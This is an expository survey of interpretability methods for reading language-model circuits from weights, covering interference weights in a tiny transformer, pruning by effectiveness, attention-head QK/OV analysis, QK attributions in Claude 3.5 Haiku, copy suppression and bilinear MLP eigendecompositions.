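*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) showed a specific interference weight doing harm in a trained language model, which neither the toy networks nor the counts of shared activity had done. The model is the one-layer transformer that connects "IN" to "utions". It has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and no normalization, so its virtual weights are exact products of matrices, with no denominator to freeze. Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the model's MLP and wrote out every connection between four kinds of units, which are the 4,096 vocabulary tokens and 1,024 text positions (5,120 possible inputs in total), the features and the output logits.

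| Connection | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits, through the OV matrices | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through the OV matrices | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
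| Inputs to inputs, in the QK matrices | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million connections, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With an error term for the transcoder, their weights reproduce the original model's output exactly. Most of the connections can't be independent of one another, because they all come from the same 2.9 million parameters.

Turner and colleagues score every weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, which is the toy model's loss definition. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $a_s$ to the logit of token $j$, the formulas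 are

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[a_s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j (1 - e^{-a_s w})\big) + a_s w\, \mathbf{1}(\text{next token is } j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. The loss is in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

The formula for effectiveness shows how a large weight can do almost nothing. Let $a_s = 1$ and $w = 2$. On a token where $p_j = 0.3$, the effectiveness is $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.7 = 0.42$. If other parts of the model have already pushed $p_j$ down to 0.0001, the effectiveness is only about 0.0002. The weight adds 2 to the logit both times, but in the second case token $j$ is so unlikely that this hardly changes the output probabilities.

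A weight's helpfulness depends on which token comes next. With $p_j = 0.3$ again, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.30 if the next token isn't $j$ and raises it by 1.70 if it is. The weight is therefore helpful on average if $j$ comes next more than about 15% of the time. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so for the weight from "IN" to "utions", the second term of the formula is always zero and the first is always negative, which means the weight can only do harm. The harm is small because the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

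Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a far more sensible list than sorting by size. "T" comes first and "E", the correct continuation of ACETYLCHOLINE, comes second. All the top entries are upper-case and pronounceable after "IN". Sorting by size isn't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters and suppress tokens like " European", and these weights are also among the most helpful.

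Sorting a feature's weights by effectiveness can also fail to separate helpful weights from harmful ones. One feature responds mostly to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but the most harmful weights stay near the top among helpful ones, because effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the output, not whether the change improves it.

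### A feature explained by inhibition

Turner and colleagues changed the calculation for weights into features to capture inhibition. They remove the weight's contribution from the feature's input, apply the feature's threshold, and compare the result with the feature's original activation, instead of multiplying an activation by the weight. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.5 receives 4 from various sources and $-3$ from a suppressor. Its total input is 1, so it is inactive. Without the suppressor, its input would be 4 and it would be active. ERA and TWERA give the suppressor's connection a score of zero on such a token, while the new calculation gives a change of 4.

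This made a difference for a feature that is active on newlines inside repeated blocks of declarations in code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights.

The weights from positions are misleading because positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The remainder is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active. The most effective weights are the negative ones from whitespace. When the surrounding text is code, newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of input through attention. The negative weights raise the amount that whitespace tokens need, so usually only the newline passes the threshold. A researcher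 who read only the largest weights would miss that attention provides the evidence of code and that the direct weights rule out the wrong tokens.

### What remains after pruning

If most of the 331 million weights are interference, removing them should leave a sparse model that a person could read. Turner and colleagues removed weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing.

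| Weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every level. But keeping 15% of the 331 million connections still leaves about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Cutting to 1%, which is close to the original number of parameters, badly damaged the model's performance.

A better score might allow more pruning, so Turner and colleagues estimated how many weights are worth keeping. They measured helpfulness directly for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens, and found that 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. Many of these values were too small to distinguish from zero, but even the clearly helpful weights made up tens of percent of the sample. Pruning by effectiveness already reaches a similar level, so a more accurate score would allow little further pruning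 if the aim is to keep every helpful weight.

That aim is very strict, because it protects even a weight that improves the loss by a billionth of a nat. Helpfulness is also concentrated in few weights. The most helpful 2.43% of the sample accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Keeping 2.43% of all the weights would leave about 8 million, less than three times the original parameter count, a possibility Turner and colleagues call intriguing. But the 2.43% corresponds to only about 190 sampled weights, so a few rare but very helpful weights outside the sample could change the figure. The figure also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which ignores what happens when many are removed together, including weights that can substitute for one another. Nobody has built the pruned version, because calculating helpfulness for all 331 million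 weights takes too much computation even in this tiny model.

Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Harmful weights appeared only in the middle and lower ranges of effectiveness, mixed with helpful ones. This makes sense because training quickly corrects a harmful weight that strongly affects the loss, but puts little pressure on one that barely affects the output.

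Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading circuits from the weights. They think the remaining problem is the choice of units. The same computation can need many connections in one set of units and few in another. Suppose 2,000 tokens can end a word, another 2,000 can begin one, and the model has learned that any word-ending token makes any word-beginning token more likely. Direct connections between tokens would need 4 million weights to represent this, all of them helpful. Adding one unit for "a word has just ended" reduces the total to 4,000 weights, 2,000 into the unit and 2,000 out of it. No pruning method would find this shorter description, because there is no interference to remove.

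The evidence that better units exist is indirect. Turner and colleagues note that several of their transcoder features respond to unrelated things and that the four attention heads probably do too, so these units could be improved. But the model was also small and still improving when training stopped, which could partly explain a dense set of helpful weights. The experiment doesn't show how the share of interference changes in larger models with many layers.

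### Training transcoders to have few connections

Instead of removing connections afterwards, researchers can penalize them while they train the transcoder. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, by a researcher who posts as jacobcd52, describes an early attempt on Pythia-70m, a model with six layers. It uses cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the outputs of attention. Every virtual weight has a switch $M_{st}$, which is either 0 or 1:

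$$a_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_s M_{st}\, V_{st}\, a_s\Big).$$

The switches are learned in training and then fixed for all inputs, so two features are either always connected or never connected. The sum leaves out the first residual vector, which every feature can still read in full. The training loss penalizes reconstruction error, both with and without the switches, and also penalizes open switches. A further term is meant to keep the sparse version close to the original model's computation.

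In principle, this approach handles inhibition better than TWERA. Training keeps a connection if it improves the reconstruction, so a strong negative weight can survive even if the two features it connects are never active together. Farnik and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained pairs of sparse autoencoders so that each output feature depends strongly on only a few input features, but those few can differ from token to token, so the fixed switches are closer to a global circuit.

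Reconstruction improved as jacobcd52 allowed more connections, but it remained worse than with ordinary transcoders even when every connection was allowed, because errors in early layers accumulate. Many features were never active, which was also true of the ordinary transcoders in the comparison. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many connections made sense. For example, a feature for biographies received input from features for words like "university" and "faculty". Other connections didn't make sense, such as a strong one to a feature that is active after the letter "y" from a feature for what follows words like "digital" and "visual". jacobcd52 doubts that these features gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders would have, but didn't make that comparison, and expects clear gains only below about 20 connections per feature.

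Memory is a further obstacle. The number of switches grows with the square of the number of features, and with the square of the number of layers. The post suggests choosing about 1,000 candidate connections per feature from statistics on which features occur together. That would make larger models feasible, but it could also throw out suppressors before training has a chance to keep them. (*Weight-sparse transformers*, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), avoid the detour through a transcoder because most of the model's own weights are zero from the start.)

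The problem of units also affected the switches. One feature in Pythia-70m responds to capitalized words after "of", as in "University of California". After training, it still had 169 incoming connections, most of which seemed to come from features for the word "of" in different contexts. A single feature for "of" would have been enough here, but the dictionary had split it into many, and the penalty on connections was not enough to make training find the single feature.

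## Attention patterns: what the QK and OV matrices settle and what the input settles

Virtual weights leave out the connections between token positions, which run through attention heads and depend on each text's attention patterns. Researchers learn the most from the weights alone in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, a case that Elhage and colleagues worked out in full.

### Two tables for each head

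In this model, the vector that enters the attention layer is just the token's embedding, if we leave position aside. Each head therefore comes down to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$T_{QK} = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E, \qquad T_{OV} = W_U W_{OV} W_E.$$

The QK table scores how strongly a current token attends to an earlier one. Each column of the OV table lists how much each possible next token gains if the head attends fully to a given earlier token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

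Together, the tables describe *skip-trigrams*, in which an earlier token and the current token jointly change the score of a possible next token. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the score of "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying, where attending to a token raises that token's score.

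One test for copying uses the eigenvalues of $T_{OV}$. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, though. The matrix with rows $(-1, -3)$ and $(3, 5)$ has only the eigenvalue 2, yet its first token lowers its own score.

The tables also predict mistakes. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the head attends to "keep", the OV table determines what it adds, and that table contains nothing about the current token. With invented numbers, where full attention to "keep" adds 2 to "mind" and 1.5 to "bay":

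| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| at | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Whatever the numbers, any head that promotes both correct phrases in this way must also promote both wrong ones. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables. They didn't measure how much the errors hurt the model's predictions, and other heads or the direct path may partly correct them.

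### Competition between positions

Because of the softmax, an earlier token with a QK score of 2 can receive very different amounts of attention:

| Scores of the other positions | Attention to the token with score 2 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.12 |
| 0 at each of 100 positions | 0.07 |

In the first row, for instance, the attention is $e^2/(e^2 + 3) \approx 0.71$. Adding 5 to every score in a row would not change the attention, so a score's size matters only relative to the other scores in that row.

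Because of this competition, one token can switch off the effect of another, which a list of skip-trigrams can't express. Suppose the first token of a three-token text is A or B, the second is C or D, and the third is always Q. The next token is T after "A C Q" and "B D Q", and F after "A D Q" and "B C Q". If each earlier token added a fixed amount in favour of T or F, no choice of amounts could get all four texts right, because the amounts for the two T texts would add up to the same total as those for the two F texts.

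Two attention heads can solve the task. When attending from Q, the first head gives B a score of 10, C and D a score of 5, and everything else 0. Attending to C promotes T, attending to D promotes F, and attending to anything else adds nothing. When the text starts with A, the head puts about 99% of its attention on C or D and promotes the right answer. When the text starts with B, it puts about 99% of its attention on B and adds almost nothing. The second head promotes the right answer in the same way for texts that start with B.

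In the first head's tables, C has a high score and a strong connection to T, but reading these entries as the rule "C, then Q, promotes T" would be wrong for every text that starts with B. Given the whole text, the tables determine the attention pattern exactly, but no single entry has the same effect in every text.

### What a second layer changes

Heads in earlier layers add their outputs to the residual vectors that a later head reads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to whether an earlier head changes the later head's queries, keys or values. Composition through values acts like an additional head, with attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. Composition through queries or keys changes where the later head attends.

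The best-known example is the *induction head*, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Take the text "Aunt Sally … Aunt". In a two-layer model, the simplest version works as follows:

1. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it, and so copies information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally".
2. At the second "Aunt", the query of the induction head matches this copied information, so the head attends to "Sally".
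3. The OV matrix of the induction head raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$. The matching in the second step comes from one term in the induction head's score:

$$A^{(1)}_{j,\,j-1}\; e_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_{j-1}.$$

The matrix product in the middle is fixed, and a researcher can check from the weights that it favours identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so the mechanism doesn't rely on the statistics of ordinary text.

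With 12 heads in the first layer, the residual vector at each position is the sum of 13 parts, the embedding and one output per head. A second-layer attention score is then a sum of $13 \times 13 = 169$ products, and all of them except the product of the two embeddings contain attention weights from the first layer. Adding MLPs complicates the score further because their outputs aren't linear in the tokens.

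Elhage and colleagues looked for heads that compose by comparing the size of a product such as $W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$ with the sizes of its two factors. Their original diagram showed the induction heads depending on a single first-layer head. They later found a bug in the code that computed these sizes, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

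### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". Because the graph freezes attention patterns, it doesn't show why the model attended to the first "Sally".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to include these reasons. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which rewrites the vector at position $i$ as

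$$x_i = \sum_m a_m(i)\, v_m + b + \epsilon_i,$$

where $v_m$ is the decoder vector of feature $m$, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error. Substituting this into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\, a_n(j)\, \big(v_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n\big) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \epsilon.$$

Each term is a *QK attribution*, and the terms add up exactly to the score. The bracket resembles a virtual weight because it depends only on fixed vectors and matrices. But it multiplies two activations, one at the attending position and one at the attended position, so a strong connection has no effect unless both features are active. (Normalization and some ways of encoding position need adjustments, since they change the effective matrix from case to case.)

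A variant of the prompt shows why pairs matter. After "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features at the current position interact with features at "Sue" for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with features of the same kind. With invented numbers, the attributions might be:

| Feature at the current position | Token after "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle |
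|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

If the head compared one combined pattern at the current position with one combined pattern at the earlier one, the two zeros would be positive. Kamath and colleagues found no strong contributions in those cells, so the head makes at least two separate comparisons. They call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, because several other pairs also contribute.

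### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attributions explain an attention score in one head, so a researcher needs to know which heads carried an edge. This is hard to work out in a graph built from transcoders, because at each layer between two features, a signal can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer and 10 layers in between, there are $13^{10}$ possible routes, or about 138 billion.

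Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one. An edge from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$ then has one attention term per head, which they call the *head loading*:

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}.$$

The edge also has a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. Without transcoders, the MLP part has no fixed strength, so these edges may be hard to interpret or may hold for only one prompt. The method explains attention, but its explanation of the MLPs is therefore more local.

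### Aunt Sally, multiple choice and bananas

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction. Their scores combine two rough rules, one favouring any name and one favouring names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where those features entered the scores of a chosen 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

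The intervention had to cover so many heads partly because other heads seem to compensate. With the attention patterns of the other heads frozen, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. Freezing therefore makes an intervention look more powerful than it would be when the model runs normally.

Kamath and colleagues also traced how "Sally" came to carry the information that it was an aunt's name. Heads moved "Aunt" information to "Sally" because first-name features there matched features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." This resembles the first step of an induction head, but the match depends on meaning and presumably also on position. They left the role of position for later work.

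In a second example, Haiku has to choose the year in which World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph led straight from the letter B to the output "B", which doesn't explain the choice. QK attributions showed that the relevant heads attend more to positions with "correct answer" features. Part of this effect comes from the constant term at the current position, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. Features for a multiple-choice question strengthen the effect.

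Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and, in some runs, also adding them to A or C. The model's answer changed as they varied the strength of these interventions, which supports their account of how it selects an option. It is less clear how the model recognizes 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contribute, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

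The clearest case for including attention is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. In both cases, important edges start from rather generic features on "banana". The heads that carry these edges, not the features themselves, explain the different answers. "Concordance heads" attend from "yellow" to "banana", and "discordance heads" attend from "red" to "banana". Pairing yellow with banana raises the concordance heads' attention scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while pairing red with banana does the reverse.

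On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer flipped to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums when the task was to check whether 18+5=23.

There is also some evidence from the weights in this case: the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which can be computed without a prompt or features, are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. This fits the idea that, in general, concordance heads respond to matches and discordance heads to mismatches. But the eigenvalues don't show which properties the heads compare, and Kamath and colleagues want more work on how widely the mechanism applies. They name each head for its role on the prompt being studied and don't expect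 that to be its only role.

All these attributions explain scores, and attention also depends on the competing scores. For two positions $j$ and $k$,

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}.$$

Once a researcher has picked a competitor, the difference between the two sets of attributions explains the preference exactly. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but a researcher still has to search by hand for the competitors that matter.

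### Reading a head's function from its OV matrix

The examples so far begin with a prompt. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, start from the weights and apply the OV table to models with many layers. Their method, MAPS, tests whether a head implements a relation such as country to capital. For a list $D_R$ of token pairs $(s, t)$, like France and Paris, it computes the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to $s$:

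$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[t \in \text{top-}k(T_{OV}, s)\big].$$

A head counts as implementing the relation if the score is at least 15%. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 for models with larger vocabularies. The study covered 20 relations in six models. Choosing the relations in advance requires a list of word pairs but doesn't require running the model.

Elhelo and Geva checked these scores against real outputs. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on prompts like "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last position. They did this once with each head attending normally and once with its attention restricted to the last token.

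| Relation | Correlation, attention restricted | Correlation, attention normal |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The restricted version mostly tests whether the OV table still predicts the head's output when the head reads a real residual vector instead of an embedding. For most relations it does. With normal attention, the output also depends on where the head attends, and for some relations, such as word to last letter, the table predicts it much less accurately.

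A second check removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation. In Pythia 12B, this lowered accuracy on country-to-capital questions from 0.97 to 0, but removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 0.95. Accuracy on control tasks barely changed. For adjectives and their comparatives, however, removing the heads also lowered control accuracy from 0.92 to 0.63. These tests could remove up to 150 heads at once, so they are stronger evidence for the group of heads than for any single head's label.

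MAPS doesn't analyse the QK matrix, so it can find a head that would turn "France" into "Paris" without showing when the head attends to "France". In GPT-2 Small, it recovered all the heads that earlier researchers had found to copy or suppress names in indirect object identification, along with 25 others whose weights suggest similar functions. Some of those 25 may perform these functions in other tasks, but the OV table alone can't show whether they do. The method also misses operations that don't map one token to another, such as those involving position, and it finds fewer functions in early layers.

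### One head across ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses both matrices to explain head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" as the next word, and the head lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

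McDougall and colleagues tested both matrices using the weights. For the OV matrix, they represented each token in the vocabulary by the output of the first MLP and calculated how the head changes the model's output scores when it attends to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the 10 whose scores fell most. For the QK matrix, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a position where the model is predicting that token. In 95.7% of cases, the head's highest attention score went to the same token.

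GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the second result could have come from a head that just matches similar tokens. McDougall and colleagues tested this by repeating the calculation with ordinary token representations on both sides. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions in particular.

They then tested the account on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the 10 most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. In a broader test, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. With $D_{\text{CS}}$ for the average KL divergence from the original predictions after this removal, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ for the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average, the share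 explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it can draw on gave 95.2%. On each text, the second restriction keeps the 5% of earlier tokens that the model's intermediate predictions favour most at the current position and leaves the head's attention weights unchanged, so it isn't derived from the QK matrix. A stricter version that limited the queries to unembedding vectors explained less. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified QK calculation isn't completely faithful and that they can't explain exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a token.

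So the 76.9% supports a fairly strong claim about a distribution, since the distribution is ordinary web text instead of one sentence template. Copy suppression may also explain some of the compensation that complicates removal experiments. When McDougall and colleagues removed the heads that copy the right name in indirect object identification, this head and a similar one had less to suppress, and the two accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation.

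### Directions inside a head

A head can do several jobs at once, so some researchers divide its matrices into smaller parts. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. For the QK matrix, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

A QK matrix can be split into pieces, each of which reads one direction at the attending position and one at the attended position, and multiplies the results. In GPT-2 Small, a QK matrix has 64 such pieces. Computing them requires no data, but it doesn't show which ones matter for a task. To find out, Ahmad and colleagues give each piece a mask between 0 and 1 and train the masks on examples of the task, with a penalty on large values.

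For indirect object identification, about 9% of the pieces across the model's attention and MLP matrices were enough for an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. Pruning worked less well for comparing years, where the pruned model's exact-match score was only 0.33, though Ahmad and colleagues describe the impact as minimal. On all three tasks they tried, the pieces selected by training reproduced the model's output distribution better than the pieces with the largest singular values did, so the size of a piece's singular value was again a poor guide to its importance.

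Ahmad and colleagues then looked inside one of the heads that copies names. Its seventh direction separates names from actions, with average values of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words like "went" and "gave". Another direction responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and the largest responds almost only to the first token of a text. These interpretations are based on activations on sample sentences, and Ahmad and colleagues say they haven't established what each direction causes in the model. The decomposition may also divide the head into the wrong units, because its directions must be perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap.

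### Replacing the attention layer

Transcoders made MLPs easier to trace by replacing them, and a natural next step is to replace attention layers too. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) questions the need for this, arguing that researchers can usually interpret an attention layer directly because it computes a readable relation between tokens. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head connects. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, however, the original graph already showed the connection but not the reason for it.

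Kamath and colleagues experimented with *multi-token transcoders*, which replace attention layers with features that linear combinations of heads carry between positions. This also avoids the billions of routes through successive heads. But errors built up in the residual stream across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. Sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers had the same problem, so Kamath and colleagues chose the residual stream instead.

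A more recent design for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, appears in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). Its transcoder has a separate encoder for each head and predicts what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream. With $z_h$ for the output of head $h$ before the final projection, the features and the prediction are

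$$a = \sigma\big([W_1 z_1, \dots, W_H z_H] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Earlier work used a single encoder for all heads, so one feature could mix several heads. Separate encoders prevent this, but an attention behaviour spread over several heads is then split into several features. Parameter decomposition approaches such behaviours differently. Each head's encoder reads $z_h$ after the original model has computed the attention pattern and used it to combine the values. The features can therefore describe what each head moved, but the QK matrix and the softmax still determine which positions it came from.

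## Models built so that their weights can be read

Transcoders and singular value decompositions help researchers interpret a model after training. Researchers can also change the model beforehand so that its weights are easier to read. The two main changes they have tried are replacing the model's nonlinear functions with multiplication and forcing most of its weights to be zero.

### Why an ordinary MLP is hard to read

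Suppose an MLP layer has two inputs and two neurons, and computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The effect of $x_1$ on the output depends on the input:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Formula that applies | Change in $f$ if $x_1$ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
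| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | $2x_2$ | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | $x_1 + x_2$ | +0.1 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 1 | $x_2 - x_1$ | −0.1 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the input determines which neurons are active, and each set of active neurons has its own formula. A researcher can list all the formulas for two neurons, but not for the 2,048 neurons in one MLP layer of even a small language model. Many newer models use smooth functions that reduce a neuron's output gradually instead of setting it to zero, but the size of the reduction still depends on the input.

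### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

Many current language models have *gated* MLP layers. These compute two sets of weighted sums from the input, apply a nonlinear function to one set, and multiply the two sets together, entry by entry. A *bilinear layer* leaves out the nonlinear function:

$$y = P\,\big[(Wx) \odot (Vx)\big].$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $P$ converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a method in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*.

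The researcher first picks a direction $u$ in the output, for example the one that raises the score of a particular token. Write $w_a$ and $v_a$ for row $a$ of $W$ and $V$, and $c_a$ for the strength with which hidden unit $a$ writes along $u$. The output along $u$ is then

$$u^\top y = \sum_a c_a\,(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12 \sum_a c_a \big(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\big).$$

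The two factors give the same product in either order, so averaging both orders changes nothing and makes $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$, which we can take to have length 1. This gives

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

The formula is exact for every input. Each eigenvector contributes separately, and the matrix $Q$ comes from the weights alone.

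The simplest interesting case is a layer that multiplies its two inputs, $x_1 x_2$. Its matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue $+\tfrac12$ along $(1, 1)$ and $-\tfrac12$ along $(1, -1)$. After scaling the eigenvectors to length 1, the decomposition reads

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

| Input | Contribution of $(1, 1)$ | Contribution of $(1, -1)$ | Output |
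|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When only one input is present, the two contributions cancel, so the output needs both inputs, as in a logical AND. The first and last rows have the same output because squaring removes the sign. An eigenvector therefore responds equally to a pattern and its negative. Keeping only some of the eigenvectors can give wrong outputs. Without $(1, -1)$, for example, the output for the input $(1, 0)$ would be ¼ instead of 0.

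### Pen strokes, adversarial patterns and the word "not"

Pearce and colleagues first applied the method to image classifiers with a single bilinear layer, using the score of each class as the output direction. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Those with negative eigenvalues mostly detect evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be. Models trained from different random weights had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of these eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy.

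Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. In an earlier interpretability challenge, a network had learned to label an image "True" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the picture. A single squared term is enough because it responds in the same way to a pattern and its negative.

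The researchers also used the eigenvectors to construct adversarial patterns, which make the classifier mistake other digits for a chosen one. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image might also activate other eigenvectors, since those of different digits overlap. So, without running the classifier, they calculated a pattern whose inner product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a selected set. The patterns lowered accuracy more than randomly shuffled versions did, and pushed predictions towards the chosen digit. In a classifier trained without added noise, the eigenvectors revealed overfitting to pixels near the edge of the image. Patterns restricted to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images also worked in this classifier, a weakness that someone studying it only on ordinary images could easily have missed.

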